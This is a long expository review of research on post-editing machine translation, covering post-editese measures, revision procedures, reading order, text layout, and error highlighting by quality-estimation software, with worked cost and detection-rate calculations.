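Here p is the share of translators who chose a particular structure. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same structure and 1 if they split evenly between two. Median entropy was almost one unit lower for translations that kept the English structure than for those that changed it. This may be partly because some sentences have only one natural structure in the other language, and it matches the English. Still, the English structure probably influences a post-editor twice, through the source text and through the draft, which often follows the same structure.

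### Measuring post-editese

Post-editese is the set of measurable features that distinguish post-edited texts from texts translated from scratch. Two common measures are simple ratios:

type-token ratio = different words ÷ all words

lexical density = content words ÷ all words

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Lexical density is the share of words that are content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). The sentence "The nurse checked the dose and the doctor checked the chart" has 11 words. Seven are different (the, nurse, checked, dose, and, doctor, chart), so the type-token ratio is 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64. Six are content words, counting "checked" twice, so the lexical density is 6 ÷ 11, or 0.55. Changing the second "checked" to "read" raises the type-token ratio to 0.73 but leaves the lexical density the same.

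The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" keep recurring. Researchers therefore compare texts of similar length or average the ratio over short stretches, such as 50 words at a time.

Toral used both measures on three existing datasets that cover five translation directions. Taraxü contains news in German–English, English–German and Spanish–German, with 101 to 272 sentences per direction. IWSLT contains 600 subtitle sentences translated from English into German and French, and a Microsoft dataset contains 1,000 news sentences translated from Chinese into English. Professionals did all the post-editing, which was light in Taraxü and IWSLT and full in the Microsoft data.

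Toral also measured how far each translation's length in characters differed from the source's:

length difference = |source length − translation length| ÷ source length

To measure grammar, Toral replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "the old nurse sleeps" became determiner, adjective, noun, verb. Software trained on news then calculated the perplexity of these sequences, which is higher the less predictable they are in a given language:

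grammar score = perplexity in the source language − perplexity in the target language

A low score means the translation's grammar is closer to what is typical of the source language. The table shows how the post-edited texts differed from the human translations, as a percentage of the human score.

| Dataset and direction | Type-token ratio | Lexical density | Length difference | Grammar score |
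|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taraxü, German–English | −2.1% | −1.0% | −38.5% | −13.8% |
| Taraxü, English–German | −1.8% | −2.5% | −33.4% | −11.3% |
| Taraxü, Spanish–German | −1.3% | −4.3% | −25.2% | −8.6% |
| IWSLT, English–German | −3.9% | −3.5% | −3.4% | −6.3% |
| IWSLT, English–French | −1.2% | −1.2% | +6.7% | −2.0% |
| Microsoft, Chinese–English | −4.8% | −0.5% | −9.9% | −3.3% |

The post-edited texts had less varied vocabulary, lower lexical density and grammar closer to the source language in all six comparisons. The difference in vocabulary was small but statistically significant in every comparison except Spanish–German. It was largest in Chinese–English, where the type-token ratio fell from 0.14 to about 0.133. Toral reports no significance tests for density or grammar.

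The large differences in length and grammar in Taraxü are less convincing. These texts were originally in Czech, and the human translators didn't work from the versions that the machines translated. A German translation made from Czech has no reason to match the length or grammar of an English version. In IWSLT, the human translators were volunteers who may not have been professionals, so differences in skill could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of post-editing. Because English needs many more letters than Chinese needs characters, the smaller length difference in the Microsoft data may only mean that the post-edited sentences were shorter.

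The machine drafts' vocabulary fits the priming explanation. It was the least varied in every comparison, with the post-edited texts falling between the drafts and the human translations. In the English–German subtitles, the drafts' type-token ratio was 10.9% below that of the human translations and the post-edited texts' was 3.9% below, so post-editors closed almost two thirds of the gap. Neural drafts led to slightly less varied vocabulary than statistical ones, but also to grammar less influenced by the source language.

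### Why other studies found less

Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), in *Translationese and Post-editese*, found no proof of post-editese. They used 87 translations and 87 post-edited texts from the English–Dutch experiment with professionals and students. They showed pairs of the best texts to 174 people, mostly students, and asked them to mark any they thought were post-edited. The participants labelled 50% of the texts correctly, no better than chance.

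The researchers also trained software to classify the texts using 55 features. It reached 68% accuracy in trials within the training set, but correctly classified only 7 of the 16 texts they had held back. Daems and colleagues warn that the dataset was small. The software would have needed to classify at least 12 of the 16 correctly to do significantly better than guessing.

These results are compatible with Toral's. If a 150-word text contains 100 different words, a 2% drop removes two of them. No reader would notice that in one text, but it can show up across hundreds of sentences. The Dutch post-editors also made about one edit for every two words, so less of the machine's wording remained to detect.

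In *What Influences the Features of Post-Editese?*, Castilho, Resende and Mitkov (2019) reported mixed results for translation from English into Brazilian Portuguese. One professional and one student lightly post-edited eight news texts and part of *Alice in Wonderland*, and another professional and student fully post-edited the same texts. In the news texts, the human translation had a type-token ratio of 0.47 and all the post-edited versions had 0.49, the reverse of Toral's finding.

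Pronouns fit the expected pattern better. English needs the "she" in "she left", but Portuguese can omit it because the verb form often makes the subject clear. On a scale where 0 means as many pronouns as in the English, the human translation of the news scored 0.61 and the machine draft 0.49. The lightly edited versions and the student's full version scored 0.48 to 0.50. The professional's full version scored 0.67, even further from the English than the human translation.

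Castilho and colleagues conclude that post-editese is most evident after light post-editing and depends on the type of text. But their light post-editors made fewer than two edits per 100 words, so those versions mostly show what the machine wrote. The professional who edited fully made about 25 edits per 100 words, compared with the student's 9. The difference may be due to skill, but with one person in each role it could equally be personal habit. The professional also edited *Alice* more than twice as heavily as the news, which suggests that text type matters partly because it affects how much people rewrite.

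Tracking how a particular phrase is translated can reveal differences that whole-text averages hide. In *Current evidence of post-editese*, Farrell reports an experiment in which students in Milan translated one short Wikipedia text into Italian and post-edited DeepL's version of another. One text contained "there are" four times. Students translating it from scratch used "ci sono" or the more formal "vi sono" in 57% of cases, compared with 89% for those post-editing DeepL's draft, which contained both.

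Farrell correctly identified 72% of the human translations and 75% of the post-edited texts just by counting "ci sono". In 2018 the same method had perfectly separated the work of three translators from that of three post-editors. Farrell concludes that the effect is weakening with DeepL, which may be true, but the 2018 comparison involved only six people, and its post-editors worked from Google Translate. Farrell also chose the texts because they contained phrases that had produced a difference before, so the figures likely overstate post-editese in ordinary texts.

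### Drafts from language models

Recent studies suggest that vocabulary still carries over from newer drafts. In *Exploration des répercussions de la TA neuronale sur la langue cible*, Schumacher (2025) compared students' translations from English into French with post-edited neural drafts. According to the summary by Scourneau and De Faria Pires, the post-edited texts had less varied vocabulary, and their syntax was closer to the English. Lexical density and average sentence length didn't differ significantly, so the result again depends on the measure.

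In Scourneau and De Faria Pires's experiment with two GPT-5 drafts, students corrected errors and rephrased sentences but hardly changed the overall variety of the vocabulary. The type-token ratio was 0.506 in the literal draft and averaged 0.503 after post-editing. For the idiomatic draft, it was 0.534 before post-editing and averaged 0.530 after.

The drafts' syntax carried over less clearly into the post-edited versions. On a measure that compares the grammatical trees of matching sentences, the idiomatic draft was 13% further from the English than the literal one. After post-editing, the gap was 3% and no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that students rephrased the most English-sounding structures, and that English and French grammar limit how much sentence structures can differ. With six students per draft, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

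### Flat style and accepted mistranslations

Priming can lead a post-editor to keep mistranslations as well as phrases that are correct but repetitive. Only the mistranslations are errors. Repetition may bore readers of a novel or an advertisement, but a patient leaflet should use the same word for "dose" throughout. Toral acknowledges this conflict between variety and consistency. None of the three datasets contained technical texts.

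The measures of post-editese can't detect a change of meaning. If a translation says the nurse checked the "date" instead of the "dose", the example sentence still has a type-token ratio of 0.64 and a lexical density of 0.55.

A flatter style can also go with better translations overall. Schumacher (2023), in *Traduction humaine et postédition*, reports that evaluators rated master's students' post-edited texts higher overall than their translations from scratch. In the GPT-5 experiment, the students with the more varied draft missed a larger share of the errors. A company therefore can't use vocabulary statistics to estimate how many mistranslations its post-editors have accepted.

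The evidence on style makes it plausible that some errors survive because of priming. If a post-editor keeps "ci sono" because it seems acceptable, they may keep a wrong word for the same reason. But a post-editor who notices that a word is wrong has a reason to look for another, which they don't have when the wording is correct. How often post-editors keep correct wording is therefore weak evidence of how often they accept errors.

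Stronger evidence comes from counting errors that originated in the draft, as researchers did at the online marketplace eBay. A comparison with translation from scratch would also help, because translators might make the same mistake without a draft. If 40% of post-editors leave a particular mistranslation in place and 10% of translators make it when working from scratch, the draft accounts for about 30 of the 40 percentage points.

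### Reducing the draft's influence

Post-editors could translate difficult sentences before looking at the draft. They would then have to choose a meaning for each ambiguous word themselves, and any difference in meaning from the draft would alert them to a possible error. No published experiment seems to have tested this. It also wouldn't help when the post-editor misunderstands a sentence and the draft contains the same error.

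According to Farrell's figures, students took about 38 minutes to translate a 262-word text and 23 minutes to post-edit it. At that pace, post-editing 1,000 words would take about 88 minutes, and translating five 20-word sentences first would add roughly 14. A quicker option would be to write down only the meaning of a key term or condition before opening the draft.

Some translators in the experiment by Green and colleagues moved Google's draft out of the text box and used only parts of it. The researchers recommend that translation software offer the draft as a reference in this way. Farrell suggests using machine translation for ideas or as a dictionary when variety matters, but expects this to save much less time than post-editing.

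Clients can also stop asking post-editors to keep as much of the draft as possible. Farrell's students had no such instruction and still needed 39–48% less time to post-edit than to translate. Freedom to change the draft suits marketing and literature better than manuals, which need consistent terms.

Asking a language model for a more varied draft takes almost no extra work at first. The prompt behind the idiomatic GPT-5 draft raised the type-token ratio by an average of 6% across 18 editorials. But in an earlier study, *Impact of automatic post-editing and prompting strategies on the linguistic features* (Scourneau, 2025), asking GPT-4o for variety when correcting machine translations produced a less varied vocabulary than using a more general prompt. Even when such a prompt works, a company that saves on stylistic editing may need to spend more time comparing the draft with the source.

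## Revision procedures that make translation errors visible

Reviewers who compare a translation with its source correct many more errors of meaning than reviewers who read only the translation. It's less clear whether the number of corrections depends on which text they read first, how many times they read the translation, or whether the software splits it into sentences. Most experiments on these questions used human translations, often by students, so the detection rates may not apply to good machine translations.

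### Reading only the translation

In monolingual revision, the reviser reads the translation and checks the source only when something looks wrong, if at all. Revisers may be tempted to work this way when most sentences are correct. Louise Brunette, Chantal Gagnon and Jonathan Hine began a study published in 2005 by assuming that an experienced reviser who knew the subject could do so. *La relecture unilingue* (Robert, 2014) reports that they soon concluded the method did not give the quality they expected.

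In an experiment by Brunette and colleagues, translators revised 23 translations against the sources (comparative revision) and then, some days later, revised the same translations without them (monolingual revision) (summarised in Ipsen and Dam, 2016, *Translation Revision*). The comparative revisions contained more improvements and were better in accuracy, readability and correctness of language. Both procedures left many errors in place and added new ones. The monolingual revisions added fewer new errors, but Brunette and colleagues still called monolingual revision "even less helpful than no revision". The monolingual round should have been easier, because the translators had already worked on these texts.

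Robert compared four revision procedures with 16 professional revisers. Each revised four French translations of Dutch press releases of about 500 words, using a different procedure for each. Master's students had written the translations. The revisers thought aloud as they worked, without a time limit and mostly at their usual workplace. A panel of specialists agreed on which errors the translations contained, and Robert counted how many of these the revisers corrected properly.

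| Procedure | All errors corrected | Accuracy errors corrected | Language and style errors corrected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only, source if in doubt | 26% | 18% | 37% | 20 min 33 s |
| Comparison with the source | 43% | 46% | 41% | 26 min 43 s |
| Comparison, then translation only | 49% | 54% | 44% | 34 min 3 s |
| Translation only, then comparison | 44% | 42% | 48% | 31 min 30 s |

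Comparing the French translation with the source raised the share of accuracy errors corrected from 18% to 46%, a significant difference (p = 0.021), and took about six more minutes. Revisers who concentrated on the French didn't correct more errors of language and style than those who compared the texts. They could have opened the source at any time, but had no reason to when an error read well.

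With a comparison, the revisers noticed 59% of the accuracy errors but properly corrected only 46%. A better reading procedure can help revisers notice errors they would otherwise overlook, but it won't help much if they don't know the right translation.

The second pass is harder to justify. Reading the translation again after the comparison took more than seven minutes and raised the share of accuracy errors corrected from 46% to 54%. Ipsen and Dam report that an analysis by Robert and Luuk Van Waes found no significant difference in quality or duration among the three procedures that included a comparison. With 16 revisers, the analysis could easily have missed a real gain of a few percentage points.

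These were human translations, and some of the students' mistranslations may have sounded odd enough to make a reviser check the Dutch. A fluent machine draft has fewer such oddities, so monolingual revision could work even less well on it. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) gives an example. A literary translator with access to the source found Google Translate's version of a passage imprecise and judged the human version better. The writers and copy editors who compared only the English versions could not check this.

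### A condition turned around

Suppose an English patient leaflet reads "Do not take unless symptoms persist for more than 3 days". A correct French translation would be "Ne pas prendre sauf si les symptômes persistent plus de 3 jours". The machine draft omits "sauf", so it means "Do not take if symptoms persist for more than 3 days".

| Patient's symptoms have lasted | English source | French draft |
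|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Don't take it | May take it |
| 5 days | May take it | Don't take it |

The draft gives the wrong advice to both patients. (Strictly speaking, neither sentence gives permission to take the medicine, but a patient would understand it that way.)

A reviser doing a monolingual pass would probably accept the French sentence because it is grammatical and sounds like a leaflet. It is also medically plausible, since many leaflets contain advice to stop self-treatment and see a doctor if symptoms last more than a few days. A reviser who knows such leaflets may find the sentence especially convincing.

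A reviewer who reads the source first can work out its meaning before the draft suggests one. The reviewer can then check both texts against a specific question, such as whether a patient who has been ill for five days can take the medicine. The English implies that the patient can, but according to the French, the patient cannot. The reviewer might have missed this contradiction by comparing only a general impression of the two sentences.

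Both sentences contain a "not", the number 3 and the same symptoms, so a reviewer who only checks that these match will pass the draft. The reviewer also has to count "unless" as a negation, along with words such as "except", "without" and "until". Negation errors are a common enough concern that *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023) tested them as a separate class of critical error.

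A reviewer who reads the French first can still find the error by then reading the English carefully, but they may already expect a warning about long-lasting symptoms and read "unless" as "if". The same kind of priming leads post-editors to keep a draft's wording, although no experiment described here tested it on conditions like this one.

### Which text to read first

Ipsen and Dam's results suggest the opposite. Six students in the last semester of a master's programme and three recent graduates had 40 minutes to revise a mobile operator's advertisement that a human had translated from Spanish into Danish. The text had 514 words and 45 errors, some of them inserted by the researchers. The revisers chose their own procedures and described them in interviews afterwards.

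The revisers detected 51% of the errors on average. The five who looked at the translation first detected between 49% and 80%, while the four who started with the source detected between 38% and 47%. The gap was even wider for errors of accuracy and completeness, where the first group detected 26 of 40 and the second 10 of 32. Without the reviser who detected 80% overall, the first group still detected 19 of 32.

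The three best revisers read the translation and consulted the source only when in doubt, then read the translation again. Their first pass resembled the procedure that did worst in Robert's experiment. Perhaps the errors in the advertisement were easier to spot in the Danish, or the best revisers preferred this procedure and would have done well with any other. Some who started with the source may have had too little time left for a final reading. Ipsen and Dam didn't assign the procedures, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations, and they describe the study as exploratory.

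Other experiments found little effect of reading order. Robert cites work by Alexander Künzli in which revisers who began with the source did significantly worse on one of three texts and showed no significant difference on the other two. Volkart and colleagues found that students corrected about half of the errors in DeepL drafts, whichever text they saw first. This result is the most relevant to post-editing because the study used machine translation and controlled the reading order.

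Most handbooks recommend starting with the translation, because the source can make foreign-sounding sentence structures seem acceptable and because the client's readers will see only the translation. Both reasons concern style more than meaning. When the draft is fluent, a reviewer has more to gain from understanding the source independently of the translation, at least in sentences that contain conditions, exceptions or instructions. This is a reason to read those sentences in the source first, but the experiments don't show that reviewers catch more errors over a whole text by reading the source first.

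### Sentence by sentence or as a whole

Läubli, Simianer and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Text Presentation on Translator Performance*, tested whether translators work better with the usual separate box for each sentence or with continuous text. They hired 20 professional English-to-German translators and gave them professionally translated news articles into which the researchers had inserted errors.

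In one task, the translators had to say whether an article contained repeated words, an omission, a nonsensical sentence or no inserted error. They could find any of these errors by checking individual sentences against the source. They were about equally accurate with separate sentences and with continuous text, but correct answers took roughly two minutes in the first layout and two and a half in the second.

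In another task, the translators revised articles containing an inserted error that could be noticed only by comparing sentences. For example, one article switched from calling a game "Pokémon Go" to calling it "Pokémon Gehen", as if "Go" were an ordinary verb. The translators corrected 69% of such errors in names, both in continuous text and in separate sentences. They corrected 35 of 61 pronouns that didn't match their noun (57%) in continuous text and 25 of 58 (43%) in separate sentences.

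The abstract recommends continuous text for revision, but the effect of layout in the revision task was not significant at the usual 5% level. Continuous text could plausibly help reviewers check pronouns, since in a segmented layout the noun a pronoun refers to may be two boxes further up. The result doesn't show that it helps them find a mistranslated condition, which they have to compare with a specific source sentence.

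Before the experiment, Läubli and colleagues interviewed eight other translators, who were mostly positive about seeing the whole document, though some feared losing their place. Several thought it would be best to switch between the whole document and separate sentences. This also fits the experiment, in which separate sentences helped with errors inside a sentence and continuous text may have helped with errors between sentences.

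*Effects of Translator–Computer Interaction Mode and Educational Levels on Textual Coherence Quality* (Liu, Xiao and Halverson, 2026) studied errors between sentences in Chinese-to-English translation. In each pair of students, one translated with a translation memory or post-edited machine translation, and the other revised the result against the source. The software divided the texts into sentences for some tasks and paragraphs for others. The final analysis included 48 students.

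Dividing the text into sentences rather than paragraphs had no significant overall effect on the occurrence, number or seriousness of coherence errors. According to the statistical results, master's students made fewer serious errors when they worked by paragraph, but the discussion section says they did better by sentence. Bachelor's students showed no significant difference. Each of the four tasks used a different text, so differences in text difficulty could be mistaken for effects of layout. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the advantage Läubli and colleagues found.

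One of the students' corrections concerned a machine translation that referred to a single oasis, because Chinese nouns usually don't mark the plural. The translator left the singular, but the reviser concluded from the rest of the text that there were several oases. Neither the English sentence nor its Chinese source would have settled this alone.

Designers of automatic checks divide the work similarly. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes software that splits texts into sentences, partly because its language model then skips less. The software checks fluency without using the source text and checks the whole document separately for consistency. This software design is not evidence about how people read.

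### Hearing the source

In the experiment with spoken sources that Volkart and colleagues cite, five professional translators and six trainees in Leeds had up to 25 minutes to revise an English translation of a 298-word French financial report. It was a human translation that had failed a translation company's recruitment test, and the researchers had added errors to bring the total to 33.

Six participants worked in silence, and five could ask to hear each French sentence in a synthetic voice, which they nearly always did. The listeners corrected 66% of the accuracy errors on average, compared with 37% for the silent group. The two groups corrected almost the same share of fluency errors, at 52% and 51%. This is what one would expect if listening made people compare the meaning more carefully. But the text had only ten accuracy errors, and each group had only five or six people, so one unusually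 good reviser could move an average by several points.

The advantage did not appear in a larger experiment with machine translation. Ciobanu, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *L'impacte de l'ús de text a veu (TTS)*, had 21 people post-edit English-to-German drafts with and without synthetic speech. With speech, they worked considerably more slowly and spent more time looking at both texts, but the quality of their translations did not change significantly. Fourteen still preferred working with speech.

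The two results may differ because the Leeds translation had many errors to find, or because the first result was partly chance. Either way, a company has little reason to require speech for every text. A reviewer who concentrates better with it could use it for the most important passages, where the extra time is easier to justify.

### Needless changes

A careful reader can also introduce errors into correct sentences. In the German–Spanish experiment with ChatGPT, twelve students corrected 37 errors but made 28 correct passages incorrect.

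Errors that reviewers introduce cancel out some of their corrections. Suppose a draft has 10 errors, and the reviewer corrects 5 of them but also makes 30 needless changes, one in ten of which introduces an error. The finished text then has 8 errors instead of 5. The needless changes also took time the reviewer could have spent looking for the other 5 errors.

Reviewers can limit this by asking "What needs to be improved?" instead of "Can this be improved?", since almost any sentence could be better. The Government of Canada's *A procedure for self revision* recommends this approach. Robert cites similar advice from Silvia Parra Galiano, who tells revisers to make as few changes as possible, to be able to justify each one and to leave the text alone if they have no strong argument for changing it.

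A client can instruct reviewers to make changes only for listed reasons, such as a difference in meaning, a language error, a breach of the glossary or an inconsistency that would confuse readers. "It sounds better" would count only if the client has asked for stylistic editing. Reviewers needn't write down a reason for every small change, but having to name one may make them reconsider. *Re-thinking translation quality* cites research suggesting that revisers who can explain a possible solution may revise better, but this doesn't show that such a rule reduces errors.

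Restricting the reasons for changes is safer than limiting their number. In Daems and Macken's experiment, professionals made the most changes to machine translations that they believed were human, and those texts improved the most. A reviewer who is told to edit lightly may leave errors that require rewriting the sentence. It's also safer to have reviewers compare every changed sentence with the source again, because a final reading of the translation alone would miss any fluent mistranslation they had just introduced.

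### The procedure, with its time cost

The following procedure combines the steps best supported by evidence and a few quick precautions. The times are per 1,000 words. Most come from Robert's experiment, so they are probably too high for a good machine draft that needs few corrections.

1. Read each source segment before its draft. If it contains a condition or an instruction, decide what the reader should do in a concrete case, such as after five days of symptoms. Reading 1,000 words takes about four minutes. The evidence on reading order doesn't favour this step, so it is a precaution against letting the draft decide what the source means.

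2. Compare the meaning segment by segment, correct what is wrong, and compare the corrected segment with the source once more. Robert's revisers needed about 53 minutes for a comparative revision, which includes the reading in the first step. Reading only the translation took them about 41 minutes, so the comparison itself added 12. This step has the strongest evidence behind it.

3. Go through the source again for numbers, negations, names and omissions. Find each item in the translation, including words such as "unless" and "except", and check that no clause or list item is missing. If 30 of 50 sentences contain something to check and each takes ten seconds, this adds five minutes. Software can match the numbers automatically, but a person still has to check whether "3 days" is a minimum or a maximum. According to Robert, Mossop's handbook also recommends checking numbers separately, but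 Mossop based this advice on reasoning because there was little research to draw on.

4. Read the whole translation without the source, preferably as continuous text. Look for contradictions, pronouns that refer to the wrong noun, names that change and mistakes made while editing. If a passage seems wrong, check the source before changing it. An extra reading after the comparison took Robert's revisers about 15 minutes.

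The total is about 73 minutes. The last reading gives the reviewer another chance to catch the error in the patient leaflet, because a later sentence may say that the medicine is for symptoms lasting longer than three days. This works only if the leaflet contains such a sentence and the reviewer remembers the earlier one.

When time is short, revisers should cut the comparison last. The choice also depends on the purpose of the text. The Government of Canada's *Revision extent of revision* gives the example of a report that a few experts will read for information, which may need only proofreading, while an organisation's annual report needs much more work. If the first report were machine translated, skipping the final reading would make more sense than skipping the comparison, because experts can cope with clumsy sentences but can't see that a "not" is missing.

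### When to pay for a second person

A second reviewer brings different knowledge and hasn't already accepted the first reviewer's interpretation. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the second student's version was usually much better than the first student's. The second student also had more translation experience, so the improvement wasn't due only to having another person check the text.

If two reviewers each correct 46% of the accuracy errors, and they miss errors independently of each other, together they correct 71%. In practice they will correct fewer, because an error that is hard for one professional is often hard for another. Two translators with the same gap in their medical knowledge may add little to each other's work. A translator and a pharmacist who reads both languages would probably make a better pair for the leaflet.

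A second comparison, like any other check, is worth its cost only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose the second person charges €40 an hour and needs 53 minutes to compare 1,000 words, which costs about €35. If four accuracy errors remain and the second person corrects 46% of them, the client pays about €19 for each error removed. If only one error remains, the price rises to about €77.

Even €77 is very little to pay for correcting the reversed instruction in the patient leaflet. As machine translation improves, a second person finds fewer errors, so each one costs more to find. The client can keep the cost down by having that person compare with the source only the passages where an error would be serious, such as doses, warnings, deadlines and payment terms. If these make up 200 of the 1,000 words, the check takes about 11 minutes and costs around €7.

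The client should choose these passages by their content, regardless of how well the draft reads. The second person should see both the source and the first reviewer's version. If they receive only the finished French leaflet, they are doing monolingual revision again and will probably accept the instruction too.

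## Highlighting suspected errors for post-editors

Translation software can highlight words it predicts are wrong, which gives a post-editor some idea of where to look. In two experiments, professionals who worked with highlights corrected more of the serious errors that researchers had inserted. They didn't work faster, and most of them said the highlights hadn't helped. In one experiment, texts edited with software-made highlights had more major errors left overall than texts edited without them.

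### How software picks the words

Highlights come from word-level quality estimation, which shows a post-editor where in a sentence the problem may be. The segment scores that some companies use to skip review don't show this.

One method is to train a model on translations in which people have marked the errors. xCOMET, a widely used model of this kind, marks suspect passages and rates the severity of each error. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Google model that also gives the type of each error and quotes the words around it to show which occurrence of a repeated word is meant.

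A second method uses the translation model's own uncertainty. For every word in a draft, the model can calculate a probability from the source and the preceding words. The software repeats this calculation, say ten times, each time switching off a random part of the model's network, and measures how much the result changes:

uncertainty of a word = variance of log(probability of the word) across the repetitions

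If the probability of "after" in "after 30 days" varies between 5% and 60%, the software highlights the word. This method doesn't require errors marked by people, but it needs access to the translation model's internals. It also can't flag a mistake to which the model consistently assigns a high probability.

The third method has another model correct the draft and highlights whatever changed. For example, one Dutch draft used the verb for "discover" in a question about how to find out whether you're flying on a Boeing. The correcting model replaced it with a phrase meaning "find out", so the software highlighted the verb. Each highlight comes with a possible correction, but many of the corrections are a matter of taste.

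### Four conditions in two languages

*QE4PE*, by Gabriele Sarti and colleagues, compared the first two methods with human-made highlights and with no highlights. The study involved 42 professionals. The comparison covered 24 post-editors, half working into Italian and half into Dutch, while the other professionals helped make the human highlights or assessed the finished texts. All 24 worked on the same English medical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,800 words in total. Each condition had three post-editors per language, with fast and slow workers spread evenly across conditions.

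The human-made highlights mark anything that at least two of three other professionals had changed when post-editing the drafts. The researchers inserted 13 serious errors into the drafts, for example by swapping numbers or corrupting an acronym. The last two rows of the table count all the major errors left in a sample of 148 segments, averaged over the three post-editors. The drafts of these segments had 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch.

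| | No highlights | Human-made | Model's uncertainty | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors highlighted | none | 65% | 100% | 62% |
| Inserted errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Major errors left, Italian | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
| Major errors left, Dutch | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |

*QE4PE* reports that highlights improved the correction of inserted errors by 16–20%, but these figures are percentage points. Post-editors corrected 44% of these errors without highlights, so the relative improvement is roughly 40%. Each condition had six people, so one unusually careful translator could raise a figure by several points.

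The uncertainty method's perfect score probably overstates how well it works. People wrote the inserted errors, and a translation model's uncertainty is likely to be high for words it wouldn't have generated. Its uncertainty may be much lower for its own mistakes.

Highlights did little to help post-editors correct a missing negation. An English abstract reported "no significant differences" in the main diagnoses, and the researchers removed the negation from the translation. Both software methods highlighted the error in both languages. Half of the post-editors corrected it without highlights, half with xCOMET's highlights, and a third with the uncertainty highlights. One reason may be that software can't highlight a missing word, only a neighbouring one, and a post-editor who checks that neighbouring word may find nothing wrong.

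The counts of major errors are less encouraging than those for the inserted errors. In three of the four comparisons, post-editors with software-made highlights left more major errors than those without highlights. Each figure comes from only three people, so the differences may be due more to the people than to the highlights. Still, a better result on 13 inserted errors doesn't establish that the whole text is better.

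No kind of highlight consistently saved time either. The researchers compared translators' speed with highlights to their speed in later work without them. Two thirds were slower with highlights on medical abstracts, some taking twice as long, but two thirds were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in the abstracts led translators to spend time checking terminology, while those in the posts often marked style problems that were quick to fix.

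### Sixteen inserted errors

*Smarter edits?* by van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which eight professionals post-edited English-to-Dutch translations of news and medical texts. Each edited eight texts of about 200 words, two in each of four conditions: no highlights, xCOMET's highlights, highlights based on automatic corrections, and those same highlights with the suggested correction displayed. The researchers rotated the texts across conditions so that differences in difficulty would not favour one condition.

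Each text contained two inserted errors, such as a serious omission or a wrong negation. Translators corrected 62.5% of these without highlights, 90.6% with either kind of highlight and 84.4% with suggested corrections. Speed and overall quality did not differ significantly between the conditions.

The counts published beside these percentages don't match them. Eight translators with two texts per condition and two errors per text make 32 cases per condition, and the percentages correspond to 20, 29, 29 and 27 of those 32. The paper instead lists 80, 125, 125 and 121 corrected errors and gives a total of 128, which is the number of cases in all four conditions together. It seems that someone subtracted the few misses in one condition from the total for all four. The paper also mentions seven errors missed when corrections were suggested, but 84.4% implies five. The percentages fit the design,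 so they are probably the figures to use.

A more important problem is that the 90.6% was measured with every inserted error highlighted. xCOMET had found only 11 of the 16, and the correcting model only 10. Van Tellingen and colleagues marked the rest by hand because they wanted to know whether highlights help people once an error is marked. A company that buys the software won't have anyone to add the missing highlights.

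### When the software misses some errors

The overall detection rate depends on how many errors the software marks and on how well the post-editor does with marked and unmarked errors:

detection rate = share marked × rate for marked errors + share unmarked × rate for unmarked errors

If xCOMET marks 11 of 16 errors, and post-editors find 90.6% of the marked ones and 62.5% of the others, they find about 82% in total. They would miss about three of the 16 errors, compared with six without highlights and one or two with perfect highlighting. (The same sum with 10 marked errors gives 80%.)

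This assumes that post-editors read the unmarked text as carefully as before. They may not, since a sentence without highlights looks as if it has already been checked. If they find only 40% of the unmarked errors, the total drops to 75%, which is still better than without highlights. Even if they found none of them, they would correct 62% of all errors, almost exactly as many as without highlights.

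Highlights can do harm if the software marks fewer errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) tested software on 600 English-to-Russian translations in which professional linguists had marked the errors. xCOMET marked 33.5% of the severe errors, the best combination of language models marked 82%, and another professional, working independently, marked 65.3%. The table combines the two software figures and xCOMET's 11 of 16 with the Dutch translators' rates.

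| Share of errors marked | Total found if unmarked errors are found as often as before | Total found if only 40% of unmarked errors are found |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 72% | 57% |
| 69% | 82% | 75% |
| 82% | 86% | 82% |

When highlights mark a third of the errors, they make the result worse if post-editors find fewer than about 48% of the unmarked ones. These totals may all be too high, because the errors that software misses are probably harder than average for people to find too.

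There is some evidence that highlights change how people edit the unmarked text, though not always in the same direction. In *QE4PE*, Dutch post-editors who saw xCOMET's highlights changed 8% of the unmarked text in the social media posts, while those without highlights changed 17% of the same text. Italian post-editors changed 18% with highlights and 6% without. Many of these edits will have been stylistic, so the percentages don't directly measure how many errors people missed.

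Two inserted errors that xCOMET did not highlight in either language provide a more direct but very small test. One was added text, which all six post-editors without highlights removed, compared with three of the six who had xCOMET's highlights. The other was a wrong acronym, which one post-editor without highlights and two with them corrected.

Comparing the whole text with its source before switching on the highlights is a sensible precaution. Popov and colleagues had one group of experts mark errors, read a report by the language models and then revise their marks. This group went from 5.6 marks per segment to 7.0, while another group, which saw the report before starting, made 6.0. But the first group had also looked at each segment twice, and nobody checked whether the additional marks identified real errors.

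### Why most translators saw no benefit

Five of the eight translators in the Dutch experiment said highlights made no difference to the errors they found, although they corrected far more of the inserted errors with highlights than without. Most of the post-editors in *QE4PE* said much the same.

Each translator met four inserted errors in each condition. On average, they corrected 2.5 without highlights and 3.6 with them, a gain of about one error over two texts. Nobody told the translators which error they would otherwise have missed, and someone who corrects a highlighted mistake naturally feels that they would have seen it anyway.

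Useless highlights are easy to notice. The translators left about half of the highlighted passages unchanged, and they had to clear the remaining highlights before moving to the next sentence. Three said this slowed them down. One post-editor in *QE4PE* called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Others noticed that the software had missed errors, so they decided to ignore the highlights and check every sentence. That is reasonable, but it removes most of the benefit of highlighting.

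Suggested corrections were much more popular. Seven of the eight translators said the suggestions helped them find errors, and six thought they worked faster, though their measured speed was no higher. They also corrected slightly fewer inserted errors than with highlights alone (27 instead of 29 out of 32), but this difference could easily be chance. A suggestion shows what the suspected problem is, so even a poor one takes less effort to dismiss than an unexplained highlight. The translators accepted about half of the suggestions.

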